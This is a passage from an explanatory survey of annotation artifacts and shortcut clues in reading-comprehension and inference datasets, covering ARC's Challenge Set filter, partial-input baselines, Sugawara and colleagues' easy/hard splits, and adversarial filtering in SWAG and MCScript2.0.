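Here p(x, y) is the probability of finding both phrases within ten words of each other, and p(x)p(y) is what that probability would be if the phrases were unrelated. The solver averages this value over all pairs of phrases and chooses the option with the highest average.

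Both solvers correctly answered a question about what a barometer measures, because many sentences on the web connect barometers with air pressure, so that question went into the Easy Set. Another question asks which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it. The answer is lustre, but "mineral" occurs unusually often with "hardness", one of the distractors. Both solvers failed, so the question went into the Challenge Set, which contains 2,590 questions. In the example with baselines A and B, this rule would keep only the 30 questions that neither solves, while baseline suppression would keep 75.

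As expected, the two solvers score close to zero on the Challenge Set (1% and 2%, because the researchers gave partial credit for ties). Clark and colleagues then ran the retrieval solver again with a different collection of text, 14 million sentences about science. It scored 20.3% on the Challenge test questions, which is below the chance level of 25% by more than the 2.5-point margin of error. It scored 62.6% on the Easy test questions, or about 49% on the whole test set. The solver therefore does much better than guessing on the exams as a whole, but worse than guessing on the third of the questions that the filter selected.

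Clark and colleagues think the likely reason is that the two collections of text are similar and point to some of the same distractors. If a clue points to the right answer in 40 of 100 four-option questions and to a distractor in the other 60, the selection rule removes the 40 and leaves a dataset in which the clue is always wrong. Any solver that relies on a similar clue will then tend to choose distractors and score below chance. A model that learns to avoid the option the clue points to can score 33% by guessing among the other three, without any knowledge of science.

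Removing solved questions only until the clue does no better than chance avoids this. If 20 of the 40 solved questions stay, the dataset has 80 questions, and the clue is right in 20 of them, or 25%. The other three options share the remaining 60 right answers, an average of 20 each, so neither following the clue nor avoiding it works better than guessing.

The problem gets worse with two solvers. If a question has three options and both solvers are always wrong, the remaining option must be right whenever they choose different ones. With four options, a disagreement leaves two possible answers, so a guess between them has an even chance of being right.

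*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* describes the same effect for single words. In the sentence pairs it examined, the word "no" was a strong sign that the second sentence contradicted the first. Deleting all the contradictions with "no" would create a new artifact, because the word would then appear mostly in pairs without a contradiction. The paper suggests balancing such clues across the possible answers instead of eliminating them, and baseline suppression does roughly that for its four rules. Sugawara and colleagues cited this risk when they divided 12 datasets into easy and hard questions. They released both groups and used them to analyse models, but did not intend the hard questions to serve as a new dataset.

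Other researchers accepted the risk and used a stronger model as the filter. To build *ReCoRD*, a dataset of cloze questions about news, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) automatically generated 770,000 questions and divided them into five parts. They trained a neural reader on four parts and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every question. They then deleted the 68% of questions that it answered correctly.

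Crowdworkers then answered the 244,000 remaining questions and got only half of them right. Some of their errors were surely careless, but this kind of filter also raises the proportion of faulty questions. If the program recorded the wrong answer, or the passage doesn't settle the question, even a good reader will usually be marked wrong, and the filter will keep the question. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only questions that a worker had answered correctly, and required two such workers for questions in the development and test sets. Baseline suppression has a milder version of this side effect, since it also removes only questions that a baseline got right.

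Models have since surpassed the 2018 scores on ARC. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) reports that Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, answered 93% of the Challenge questions correctly when it saw all the options together, but 64% when it had to rate each option without seeing the others. Some questions, such as which of several animals has the greatest mass, make little sense in the second format. Borchmann estimates that such questions make up 31% of the Challenge Set and 21% of the Easy Set. The filter may have caused this difference between the sets, because both of the 2018 solvers also rated each option separately.

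## 2018: how much models could answer from part of the input

The filters used from 2016 to 2018 removed clues that someone had thought of in advance. A partial-input test doesn't require anyone to list the clues first, because a model trained on part of the input will use whatever clues it finds there. In 2018, three groups of researchers ran such tests on well-known datasets.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues studied two datasets of sentence pairs, SNLI and MultiNLI. To create the pairs, crowdworkers read a sentence (a photo caption in SNLI) and wrote three more: one definitely true given the first, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. The researchers withheld the first sentence and trained a simple word-counting classifier to tell which of the three instructions the worker had followed.

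The classifier labeled 67.0% of SNLI examples and 53.9% of MultiNLI examples correctly. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3% on SNLI and 35.4% on MultiNLI. After correction for guessing, with those scores as the chance level, the estimated share of examples answerable from part of the input is about 50% in SNLI and 29% in MultiNLI.

Some of the clues came from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines showed workers a sentence about two dogs running through a field, with three sample answers: a true one (there are animals outdoors), one that might be true (some puppies are running to catch a stick), and a false one (the pets are sitting on a couch). "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of a true sentence, and a purpose clause, like "to catch a stick", became a sign of one that might be true. For false sentences, workers often wrote "nobody" or "no",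 or had someone "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was also a sign of a false sentence, probably because so many of the photos were of dogs.

Sentence length also helped the classifier, since the sentences that might be true tended to be longer than the true ones. Even the five words that most strongly indicated a false sentence in SNLI each appeared in at most 3.2% of the false sentences, so the classifier must have combined many weak clues. The term "annotation artifacts" for such patterns caught on quickly and appeared in the title of *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), which proposed a training method that makes models rely on them less.

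Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into easy ones, which the classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones. They tested three strong models that saw both sentences, and the best scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts and that the field had overestimated its progress.

A partial-input test can't establish that conclusion. The test shows that a model could label many pairs without the first sentence, but a model given both sentences may still use both. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took pairs that a partial-input model had labelled correctly and rewrote the context so that a different label became correct. Models trained on full pairs were able to follow the new context even though the clue in the second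 sentence still suggested the old label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) tested more tasks and datasets and found that full-input models sometimes rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data.

### Scrambled questions and scrambled passages

Kaushik and Lipton ran the partial-input test on five reading datasets. Programs had generated the questions for four of them, so most of the clues the two found cannot come from crowdworkers' habits. bAbI has 20 tasks built from templates with a vocabulary of 150 words. The Children's Book Test gives 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book and asks for a word missing from the 21st, with ten options of the same part of speech. The other two generated datasets were Who-did-What and the CNN news questions. Crowdworkers wrote the questions only for SQuAD, which has over 100,000 questions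 about Wikipedia passages.

The researchers replaced part of each item with uninformative text rather than deleting it, so they didn't have to change the models' designs. For the passage-only version, they kept each passage and its answer but attached a randomly chosen question. For the question-only version, they scrambled the passage. If the model had to pick its answer from the passage, they scattered the possible answers through gibberish.

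They trained three kinds of model. The memory network stores the passage in pieces and looks up those that match the question. The Gated-Attention Reader reads the passage several times. QANet was then one of the best systems on SQuAD. The table shows accuracy in per cent, except for SQuAD, where it shows F1, a score that gives partial credit when the model's answer overlaps the correct one.

| Dataset | Model | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
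|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, task 3 | Memory network | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| bAbI, task 13 | Memory network | 94 | 18 | 94 |
| bAbI, task 18 | Memory network | 93 | 91 | 53 |
| bAbI, task 20 | Memory network | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Children's Book, names | Memory network | 35.0 | 29.1 | 24.1 |
| Children's Book, names | Gated-Attention | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book, common nouns | Gated-Attention | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
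| Children's Book, verbs | Memory network | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book, prepositions | Memory network | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| CNN | Gated-Attention | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | Gated-Attention | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| SQuAD | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

Without the question, the memory network reached at least 50% on 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks. On task 3 it scored 21 points higher without the question than with it. A model that sees the question too has all the information the passage-only model has, so its lower score can only mean that it learned badly. The full model also scored lower than a partial-input model on verbs and prepositions in the Children's Book Test, for the same reason. A small gap between the partial and full scores can therefore mean either that many items can be answered from part of the input or that the full model is poor.

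In the rows for names, the benefit of the passage depends on the model. Adding the passage to the question raises accuracy by only six points with the memory network, but by 24 with the Gated-Attention Reader. Kaushik and Lipton also reported that the last of the 20 sentences was enough for comparable accuracy, based on a version of the memory network that scored 22.6% on names with the full passage and 22.8% with the last sentence. Since another model gets 75%, this one is making little use of any sentence, and its scores are very weak evidence about whether the other 19 matter.

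High question-only scores on the Children's Book Test are not very surprising. Each question is a sentence with a missing word, and anyone who knows English can often fill it in without the rest of the story, especially if the word is a preposition. But a question that can be answered this way tests knowledge of the language more than reading.

### What suppression left in Who-did-What

Who-did-What is the most telling case, because Onishi and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of four simple baselines to about chance (32%). The Gated-Attention Reader still scored 52.2% when given only the passage. This was slightly better than the five other baselines they had reported, which scored 46% to 52% even though they were given the question.

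After correcting for guessing, the model could answer about 30% of the questions from the passage alone. Before suppression, choosing the most frequent person was enough to answer 43%, and a trained model would presumably have answered more. Suppression therefore probably reduced how much a model could answer from the passage alone. But it removed four known clues, and the model learned others from training data filtered the same way.

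Kaushik and Lipton suspected that the reader had memorised facts about particular people, since Who-did-What keeps real names. A reader trained on over 100,000 questions can learn who tends to be the answer. Or it may have combined the suppressed rules. Repeating the passage-only test with placeholders instead of names would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

The CNN questions use placeholders for names, and Kaushik and Lipton thought CNN the most carefully designed of the fill-in-the-blank datasets they tested. Whether it gives away less than Who-did-What depends on the measure. A CNN passage mentions 26 people, places and other named things on average, so a random guess is right about 4% of the time. The passage-only score of 38.3% therefore covers about 36% of the gap between chance and a perfect score, compared with 30% for Who-did-What. But the model given the full input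 also does better on CNN, and the passage-only model's lead over chance is 47% of the full-input model's lead on CNN, compared with 58% on Who-did-What.

### Why SQuAD looked sound

QANet's F1 on SQuAD fell from 79.1% to 4.0% without the passage and to 14.8% without the question. Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed", but most of the drop comes from the span format, in which a blind guess is almost never right. In the version without the passage, the model has to find the right span among random words.

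Passage-only accuracy has its own ceiling because several questions share each passage. If a passage has five questions with five different answers, a model that cannot see the questions gives the same answer to all of them and gets at most one right. Its accuracy on that passage cannot exceed 20%, even if it can identify all five answers from the text.

A low score on a partial-input test does not rule out clues that depend on the question and the passage together. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) cite the conclusion about SQuAD as an example of reading too much into a low score. They illustrated the problem with an invented dataset in which each item has two sentences and one of three labels. They hid a code letter in each sentence, using A, C or E in the first and B, D or F in the second. Each of the nine possible pairs corresponds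 to one label, but each letter appears equally often with all three labels. A model that sees only one sentence can therefore do no better than chance, while a model that sees both can score 100% by memorising the nine pairs.

Feng and colleagues then looked for such clues in SNLI. A stronger classifier than the one from 2018 scored 70.1% from the second sentence alone. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised its score to 74.6%, cutting its errors by 15%. The word "camera", for instance, helped it reject a sentence about a crying boy, apparently because people in the training captions smile at cameras.

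Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) tested SQuAD itself in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*. They replaced every word in the passage and the question with a code that gave only its part of speech and a number, such as "noun27". A word that occurred in both got the same code. They then trained BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text, on the coded items. It reached an F1 of 61.2%, compared with 91.5% on the original text. For a question about whom the Virgin Mary appeared to in Lourdes in 1858, it correctly marked the three codes that stood for Saint Bernadette Soubirous. The codes hid the words' meanings, but the model could still match codes from the question to the passage and mark the nouns nearby.

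### The first words and the most similar sentence

In 2018, Sugawara and colleagues looked for clues of this kind in 12 datasets, including SQuAD and MCTest. Their first heuristic gave a neural reading-comprehension model only the first one, two or four words of each question. For a SQuAD question about when hackers got into Sony's e-mail system, the model found the answer, "November 2014", from the first word alone.

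The second heuristic finds the sentence in the passage that shares the most words with the question, leaving out very common words and ignoring word endings, and checks whether it contains the answer. That sentence contained the answer for 76.3% of SQuAD questions. The reader's F1 was 80.6% on those questions and 66.4% on the rest.

The first few words of a SQuAD question were less useful. The model's F1 was 14.9% with one word and 44.6% with four, compared with 77.2% with the whole question. In WikiHop, the first word was almost as useful as the full question, with the model giving exactly the right answer to 42.0% of questions from the first word and 43.8% from the full question. WikiHop questions are database entries such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England", so the first "word" identifies the kind of answer needed.

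The researchers then divided each dataset into easy and hard subsets. A question was hard if the reader failed to answer it when given only the first two words of the question, and the answer was not in the sentence most similar to the question. All other questions were easy. The reader for the multiple-choice datasets was again the Gated-Attention Reader. The table shows its accuracy on three of these datasets and the share of questions in two of the groups, all in per cent.

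| | MCTest | RACE | MCScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Full question | 34.3 | 42.7 | 75.5 |
| First four words | 36.1 | 38.4 | 73.7 |
| First two words | 33.9 | 37.7 | 71.1 |
| First word | 34.9 | 36.4 | 70.9 |
| Answer in most similar sentence | 33.1 | 40.8 | 74.0 |
| – share of questions | 33.5 | 23.2 | 17.7 |
| Answer elsewhere | 34.9 | 43.3 | 75.8 |
| Hard subset | 4.3 | 23.5 | 28.7 |
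| – share of questions | 62.4 | 58.8 | 27.1 |

In all three datasets, the reader lost at most about six points when it was given only the first word of the question. It also did no better when the answer was in the sentence most similar to the question, so it apparently did not match the question's words to the passage the way the span reader did on SQuAD.

### The 4.3% on MCTest

The most striking result in the table is the reader's 4.3% score on MCTest's hard subset. Random guessing would score 25% on those questions, so the low score has to come from how the researchers chose them. It doesn't show that the reader can't answer questions without the shortcuts.

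A question could enter the hard subset only if the reader had already answered it wrongly from the first two words. A reader that ignored the question entirely would pick the same wrong option when given the full question, and so would score 0% on the hard subset however easy or difficult those questions were. On MCTest the reader was close to this extreme. It scored 34.3% with full questions and 34.9% with the first word, a difference of five questions out of 840. The 4.3% therefore mainly measures how often the rest of the question changed a wrong choice into the right one.

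The published sizes of the hard subsets raise another doubt. In the easy part of ARC, 48.7% of the questions have their answer in the most similar sentence, so at most 51.3% could be hard under the stated rule, but the listed share is 53.9%. The MCTest share is possible but strange, because it implies that the reader, given two words, solved 89% of the questions whose answer was in the most similar sentence, but only 33.1% of them with the full question. Sugawara and colleagues may have used a stricter rule for the multiple-choice datasets than they describe. If they counted those questions as easy only when the reader solved them, the score on the hard subset would be even more a result of how the questions were selected.

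They took the question's small effect on the reader's score as a sign that MCTest is difficult. A simpler explanation is that the reader had learned very little, because MCTest has only 1,480 training questions. The reader's 34.3% is far below the 57% to 66% that word matching scored in 2013, and other neural models had also done better. Trischler, Ye and colleagues (2016), in *A Parallel-Hierarchical Model for Machine Comprehension on Sparse Data*, passed 50% just by adding up the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the words and comparing the sums. They could train their full network on so few questions only by first setting it up to perform simple heuristics like this one. It then slightly outperformed the best earlier system.

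Always choosing the longest option is enough to match the Gated-Attention Reader on MCTest. *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that this rule gets 34.6% on MC160, 35.0% on MC500, and 34.9% on the two test sets together. The model may not have used length, but it could have got its whole score without the story or the question. The result is little evidence about stronger systems, which did use the story and whose scores may be inflated for different reasons.

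### Checking the hard questions by hand

A question can also be hard for a model because it is faulty, so Sugawara and colleagues labelled 30 questions from each subset of each dataset, 720 in all. They recorded whether each question was sound, the least demanding skill that would answer it, and whether the answer required more than one sentence. The person labelling a question saw the right answer but not the question's subset or the model's prediction.

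The proportion of sound questions varied a lot between datasets. All 60 MCTest questions were valid, but 24 of the 60 from the ARC Challenge Set could not be answered from the textbook passages supplied with them. In NewsQA, a span dataset about news stories, 22 of 60 were ambiguous. For one question about the name of a flight, the only accepted answer was "93", although "Flight 93" is just as good. In SQuAD, seven of the 30 easy questions had only one candidate answer of the right kind in the passage, compared with three of the hard ones.

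For the three multiple-choice datasets, the percentages of valid questions with each label were:

| | MCTest easy | MCTest hard | RACE easy | RACE hard | MCScript easy | MCScript hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching is enough | 56.7 | 46.7 | 17.2 | 6.7 | 36.7 | 46.7 |
| Needs outside knowledge | 30.0 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 43.3 | 20.0 | 36.7 |
| Needs several sentences | 46.7 | 73.3 | 58.6 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 30.0 |

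With 30 questions in each sample, ten percentage points are only three questions, so most of these differences could be luck. The clearest pattern is in the last row. In MCTest, 22 of the 30 hard questions needed several sentences, compared with 14 of the easy ones, and ten of the 12 datasets differed in the same direction. The hard subsets seem to contain somewhat more demanding questions. But nearly half of the hard MCTest questions still needed only word matching, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 4.3% if that score is supposed to measure difficulty.

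The MCTest result also shows why Sugawara and colleagues did not want the hard subsets to become new datasets. The reader's choice is wrong for 95.7% of the hard questions, so a model that rules out that option and guesses among the other three would score 32%. They recommended instead using the two heuristics while people are still writing the questions.

### The same datasets with a stronger reader

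Sugawara and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that withholding information shows something about a question only if the model can answer that question with the full input, so the test needs a reasonably good model. By then they had one in BERT, which they had first trained on RACE. It scored 87.8% on MCTest with the full input, 61.6% without the question, and 32.5% without the story.

They had trained this model on complete items and removed parts only when they tested it, so it was never trained to answer without them. Si and colleagues trained a separate copy of BERT on each partial version. Their results, again in per cent, include only the later, larger part of MCTest and the high-school part of RACE.

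| | MC500 | RACE, high school | MCScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Longest option | 35.0 | 29.2 | 55.0 |
| Options only | 38.3 | 45.3 | 72.5 |
| Question and options | 38.7 | 51.5 | 76.8 |
| Passage and options | 59.5 | 57.8 | 84.5 |
| Full input | 69.3 | 64.7 | 87.7 |

BERT's scores without the passage correspond to 18% of answers being given away in MCTest's MC500 set, 35% in RACE and 54% in MCScript. Word matching had instead suggested that MCTest was far easier than RACE. The results differ because MCTest questions often repeat the wording of the story, which helps word matching but is no use to a model that cannot see the story.

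Part of the gap may also come from the amount of training data. BERT could learn the habits of RACE's writers from 62,445 high-school questions but had only 1,200 questions from MC500, so it may have missed faint clues in MCTest. Most of the signal it found in MC500's options could be length, since always choosing the longest option scores only about three points less. MCTest's invented stories probably also contribute to the gap, because a reader can't use general knowledge to work out what a particular turtle did in a grocery store.

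At the other extreme, MCScript's crowdworkers wrote questions about everyday activities without seeing a particular passage (Ostermann, Modi and colleagues, 2018), so some of the 54% reflects the common sense that the dataset's designers set out to test.

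## 2018 to 2019: choosing distractors that a classifier cannot spot

Baseline suppression and the ARC rule both delete a flawed question, even if the flaw is only in its distractors. In *SWAG* (2018), Zellers, Bisk and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented adversarial filtering, a method that keeps the question and automatically chooses better distractors. A program trains a classifier to tell right answers from distractors, replaces the distractors that the classifier easily identifies with harder ones, and then trains a new classifier on the result.

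SWAG tests prediction of what happens next in a video, not reading comprehension. Each of its 113,557 questions gives one caption, the first words of the next, and four possible endings for that second caption. In one question, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano. In the correct ending, she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. In the distractors, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll, smiles with someone as music plays, or watches dancers from the crowd.

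### A pool of machine-written endings

The right endings come from real captions of YouTube clips and films, so nobody had to write them for the dataset. A language model generated the distractors, with 1,023 different endings for each caption. Zellers and colleagues trained five copies of the model, first on books and then on the captions, so that no copy completed a caption whose real ending was in its training data. The generated endings usually stayed on topic but often made no physical sense.

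Writing distractors with a program avoids the clues left by crowdworkers' habits but introduces a new one. People wrote the real captions and a program wrote all the distractors, so a model can score well just by recognising machine-written text. The researchers first tried to prevent this with simple rules based on how probable each ending was under a language model, but found that models could still exploit the remaining clues. They then used a filter that learns to identify the clues.

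The formal aim is a dataset on which a classifier can learn nothing useful. Let *D* be a dataset of *N* items and *f* a type of classifier. Leave out item *i*, train *f* on all the others, and measure its error *L* on item *i*. Repeating this for every item gives an average error:

I(D, f) = (1/N) × the sum over all *i* of L(*f* trained on *D* without item *i*, item *i*)

Zellers and colleagues call a dataset adversarial for *f* if this error is high. The test items must be left out of training because a classifier can memorise the items it trains on. A high error on the items left out means that what the classifier learned from the rest of the dataset did not help it classify them.

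No program can search directly for the distractors that make this error as large as possible. There are more than 10²¹ ways to choose nine endings out of 1,023 for a single question, and each choice changes what the classifier learns about all the others. Adversarial filtering therefore improves the choice step by step:

1. Start with nine distractors from the pool for every question.
2. Split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
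3. Train the classifier on the larger part.
4. In each test question, find the easy distractors, meaning those that the classifier scores lower than the right ending. Replace two of them with endings from the pool that get higher scores.
5. Go back to step 2 with a new random split, and stop when further rounds make no difference.

In the published pseudocode, a replacement only has to score higher than the distractor it replaces, and may still score lower than the right ending. A question can therefore need many rounds of replacement, and SWAG's filter ran for more than 100 rounds.

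Training a new classifier each time avoids the problem with ARC's Challenge Set, where a clue could end up pointing away from the right answer. Suppose machine-written endings tend to be longer than real ones. A classifier that never changed would keep rating short endings as more likely to be real, so the program would choose shorter and shorter distractors until the longest option was usually right. In adversarial filtering, the next classifier would learn this new pattern and rate long endings higher, so the program would bring back longer distractors. The swapping should settle down only when length no longer helps the classifier find the right answer.

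### Four models of style

The filtering model, whose predictions drive the filter, combined four small networks. The first received only the lengths of the caption and the ending and some measures of how predictable they were under a language model. The second averaged the word vectors of the second sentence, ignoring word order. The third processed runs of two to five words in that sentence. The fourth processed the whole sentence, with every word outside the 100 most common replaced by its part of speech.

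Zellers and colleagues deliberately withheld the first caption from all four classifiers. They wanted to remove differences in style, which should not help predict what happens next in a video. They did not try to remove endings that are unlikely in any context, such as someone riding a horse using a hose.

To save computing time, the first 100 rounds of filtering used only the network that relied on length and predictability. Choosing distractors that this network misclassified barely lowered the accuracy of all four models combined, which had started at about 60%. Their combined accuracy fell close to chance only after the filter also used the other three models. As in Who-did-What, filtering with one type of model had left clues that other types could use.

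### The human check

A filter that selects distractors resembling the right answer will sometimes select one that is also right. Mechanical Turk workers therefore saw each caption with the real ending and five of the nine surviving distractors. They labelled endings as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best and second best.

The workers ranked the real ending first or second in 73.7% of cases, and the researchers used it as a right answer only in those cases. The researchers took the distractors from the machine-written endings that the worker had not called best or gibberish. When a worker ranked a machine-written ending first and the real one second, the researchers also made a training question with the machine-written ending as the right answer. As a result, about 23% of SWAG's questions have only machine-written endings.

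This check was necessary because workers labelled a third of the machine-written endings "likely". The whole dataset cost only $23,000, or about 20 cents per question, because workers judged endings but did not write any.

Five workers each answered 100 of the finished questions, and their majority answers were right 88% of the time. The best model reached 59.2%, which BERT easily passed within months.

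The scores of models that saw only the endings are more informative. Choosing the shortest ending scored 27%, and a network with ordinary word vectors scored 31.8%, against a chance level of 25%. The same type of network scored 42.9% with vectors from ELMo, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. After correction for guessing, the network with ordinary vectors could answer 9% of the questions from the endings alone, and the one with ELMo vectors could answer 24%. The filter had removed most of the clues that simple models could use, but a stronger model could use more of the clues that remained.

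With the full captions, the ELMo network scored 50.6%. It could therefore get about 70% of its lead over chance without knowing what the video was about. Some of that 70% may come from common sense rather than style, because the researchers had deliberately designed the filter to leave in endings that are absurd in any context. They expected subtle artifacts to remain, and suggested running the filter again whenever better language models became available.

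### Questions written without a passage

The method soon reached crowdsourced reading comprehension through MCScript, the dataset with two options per question. MCScript is about script knowledge, or knowledge of how everyday activities like baking a cake or taking a bus usually go. Its designers wanted readers to have to infer the answers from this knowledge.

Ostermann and colleagues tried three ways of collecting questions. First, they had people write questions about a story in front of them, but too many of the questions and answers repeated the story's wording. Next, they took questions about one story and attached them to another on the same activity, but most made no sense there. Finally, they showed workers only the name of an activity and asked them to imagine testing a child who had just heard a story about it. The third method gave questions that fitted many stories, so they used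 it for the dataset.

Each worker wrote 15 questions about an activity for 50 cents, and ten workers covered each activity. The researchers then attached 15 randomly chosen questions to each of the 20 stories about that activity. This produced 300 story-question pairs from 150 questions, so each question appeared with two stories on average. Since the researchers split the dataset by story, the same question could appear in both the training set and the test set.

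This was a problem because the answer often did not depend on the story. *MCScript2.0* (Ostermann, Roth and Pinkal, 2019) gives the examples "Where did they wash their hair?", which almost always has the answer "in the shower", and a question about where someone made scrambled eggs, to which the answer is "on the stove". *SemEval-2018 Task 11* (Ostermann, Roth and colleagues, 2018), which describes a public competition on the dataset, includes a question about how long it took to pump up some tyres, with the options of a few minutes and a few hours. Few of the stories cover a long time, so the shorter answer is usually right.

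The choice of distractors probably made this worse. Up to five workers wrote a right and a wrong answer for each question and story, and the researchers used the most common wrong answer as the distractor. A wrong answer that several people think of for one story will probably come up for other stories too, so a model could learn stock distractors as well as stock answers.

### A logistic regression that came close to the best networks

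Only three of the 11 teams that described their systems for the competition used any source of common-sense knowledge. The best system scored 84%, compared with 98% for people. The second-placed team's system included a logistic regression, a very simple model that would have come fourth on its own.

A logistic regression gives each feature of an option a weight, adds up the weights, and converts the total into a probability that the option is right. The one in *MITRE at SemEval-2018 Task 11* (Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) used the words of the option, the words the option shared with the story, and every pairing of a question word with an option word. It also used the lengths of the story, question and option, and counts of the words they had in common. It scored 79.66% on the test set, compared with 80.23% for the team's best neural network.

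Under the model's published weights, an option's score rose by 1.28 for each word that also occurred in the story and fell by 0.56 for each word of length. "Hour" lowered the score, because most of the activities are short. "Narrator" raised it, because the stories are in the first person and the narrator usually did the things described. "Friend" had a weight of −1.97, apparently because workers often invented a friend when they needed a wrong answer, but an option with that word regained 2.03 if the story also mentioned a friend.

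Merkhofer and colleagues also trained small neural networks without the story. On the development set, these scored 71.9% with the options alone and 73.2% with the question and options. When the team added the story, accuracy often stayed at or below 73.2%. Much of MCScript's weakness was therefore visible before anyone tested it with BERT.

Stock answers do involve some common sense, such as knowing where people wash their hair. But a model can learn them from the training questions without any wider knowledge of the activity, and the remaining questions were not much better as a test of script knowledge. Ostermann and colleagues read 50 questions that the logistic regression got wrong and judged that script knowledge was only marginally relevant to over 90% of them. One was whether it would have been easier to plant a tree with help.

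### Hiding the sentence that holds the answer

For MCScript2.0, Ostermann and colleagues kept the old stories, added 1,800 on 90 new activities, and collected new questions. Workers saw the story but had to ask about one sentence. A program selected about a quarter of the sentences, excluding those that were very long or had very little content. In trials that only highlighted the sentence, many questions were still too general or made no sense. The final task therefore gave workers a phrase from the sentence. One group asked about a noun phrase, and another used a verb phrase to ask when something happened.

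The researchers then removed the chosen sentences from the story before anyone wrote answers. One story about baking a cake describes preheating the oven, preparing the batter and testing the cake with a knife, but the sentence about putting the pan in the oven is gone. One question is when the pan was put in the oven. The right answer is after mixing the batter, and the distractor is after eating the cake. A reader has to know how baking works to choose between them.

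The software also rejected yes/no questions, which had made up 29% of MCScript. Half of the final 19,821 questions need script knowledge, compared with 27% in MCScript.

Five workers judged whether each question had an answer, either in the remaining text or through common sense. Those who thought it did wrote one right answer and one plausible wrong answer. The researchers kept a question only if at least three workers had written answers, so each question had three to five possible distractors, all by different people. They used the most common right answer, and the filter chose one of the distractors.

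The filter had far fewer candidates to choose from than SWAG's 1,023 endings. If all five workers wrote something absurd, it could only select the least absurd answer. But people had written both the right and the wrong answers, so the filter didn't have to remove signs of machine writing.

### One question through two rounds

MCScript2.0 used the logistic regression model by Merkhofer and colleagues for filtering. Unlike SWAG's four networks, this model used the passage and question as well as the options, so filtering could also counter word matching and stock answers.

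The program began with a random distractor for every question. It took the questions of 250 stories at a time, trained the classifier on all the other stories with their current distractors, and scored every possible distractor in the group. It then gave each question the distractor that the classifier rated most likely to be right. The program repeated this process over all the groups until a full pass changed no more than 50 distractors.

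The cake story has another question, "What did they put in the oven?", with the answer "the cake mix" and the distractor "utensils". Suppose workers had also suggested "ice cream", "pizza" and "a knife and the recipe". These three suggestions and the second-round weights below are invented. The example uses only two of the classifier's many features and does not count the words "a", "and" and "the".

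This example assumes that the weights in the first round are close to those from MCScript. An option gains 1.3 for each of its words that occurs in the story and loses 0.6 for each word it contains. "The cake mix" counts as two words, one of which is in the story, so its score is 1.3 − 1.2 = 0.1.

| Option | Words | Words in the story | Score, round 1 | Score, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cake mix (right) | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
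| ice cream | 2 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| pizza | 1 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| a knife and the recipe | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| utensils | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

Suppose the random starting distractor is "ice cream". The classifier scores the cake mix at 0.1 and "ice cream" at −1.2, so it gets the question right. The filter therefore replaces "ice cream" with "a knife and the recipe", which has the highest score of the four possible distractors at 1.4, and the classifier would now get the question wrong.

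Across the dataset, distractors with words from the story likewise replace those without, so such words become a much weaker sign of the right answer. They may still help a little, because for some questions no worker wrote a distractor containing them. In this example, the weight for a story word falls from 1.3 to 0.3 in the second round, while the weight for length stays the same.

The scores change, and "utensils" now has the highest of the four at −0.3, so the filter replaces "a knife and the recipe" with it. The new classifier also scores "utensils" above the cake mix, so it gets the question wrong. A third classifier, trained on the new distractors, might produce a different choice, but fewer and fewer questions change as the weights stabilize.

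The researchers tried groups of between 50 and 500 stories, and the classifier's accuracy fell close to chance after a single pass with every size. They chose 250 because that size left accuracy closest to chance at the end.

### How far the scores fell

Ostermann and colleagues tested the logistic regression and two neural networks, the attentive reader and TriAN, on both datasets. The attentive reader gives more weight to the parts of the passage that seem relevant to the question. TriAN compares the passage, question and option with one another and looks up related words in ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts. A larger version of TriAN won the MCScript competition. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where chance is 50. "Script" means questions that need script knowledge, and "text" means questions that the passage answers.

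| | MCScript, all | Script | Text | MCScript2.0, all | Script | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 79 | 76 | 81 | 61 | 56 | 67 |
| Attentive reader | 72 | 75 | 71 | 65 | 63 | 68 |
| TriAN | 80 | 79 | 81 | 72 | 67 | 78 |
| Humans | 98 | – | – | 97 | – | – |

Human scores hardly changed, so the new questions and distractors did not make the dataset noticeably unfair. All three models did worse, mostly on questions that need script knowledge. On MCScript, the attentive reader had done better on those questions than on questions that the text answers, probably because it had memorised stock answers. On MCScript2.0, it did worse on the script questions than on the text questions, as expected if they require an extra step of inference.

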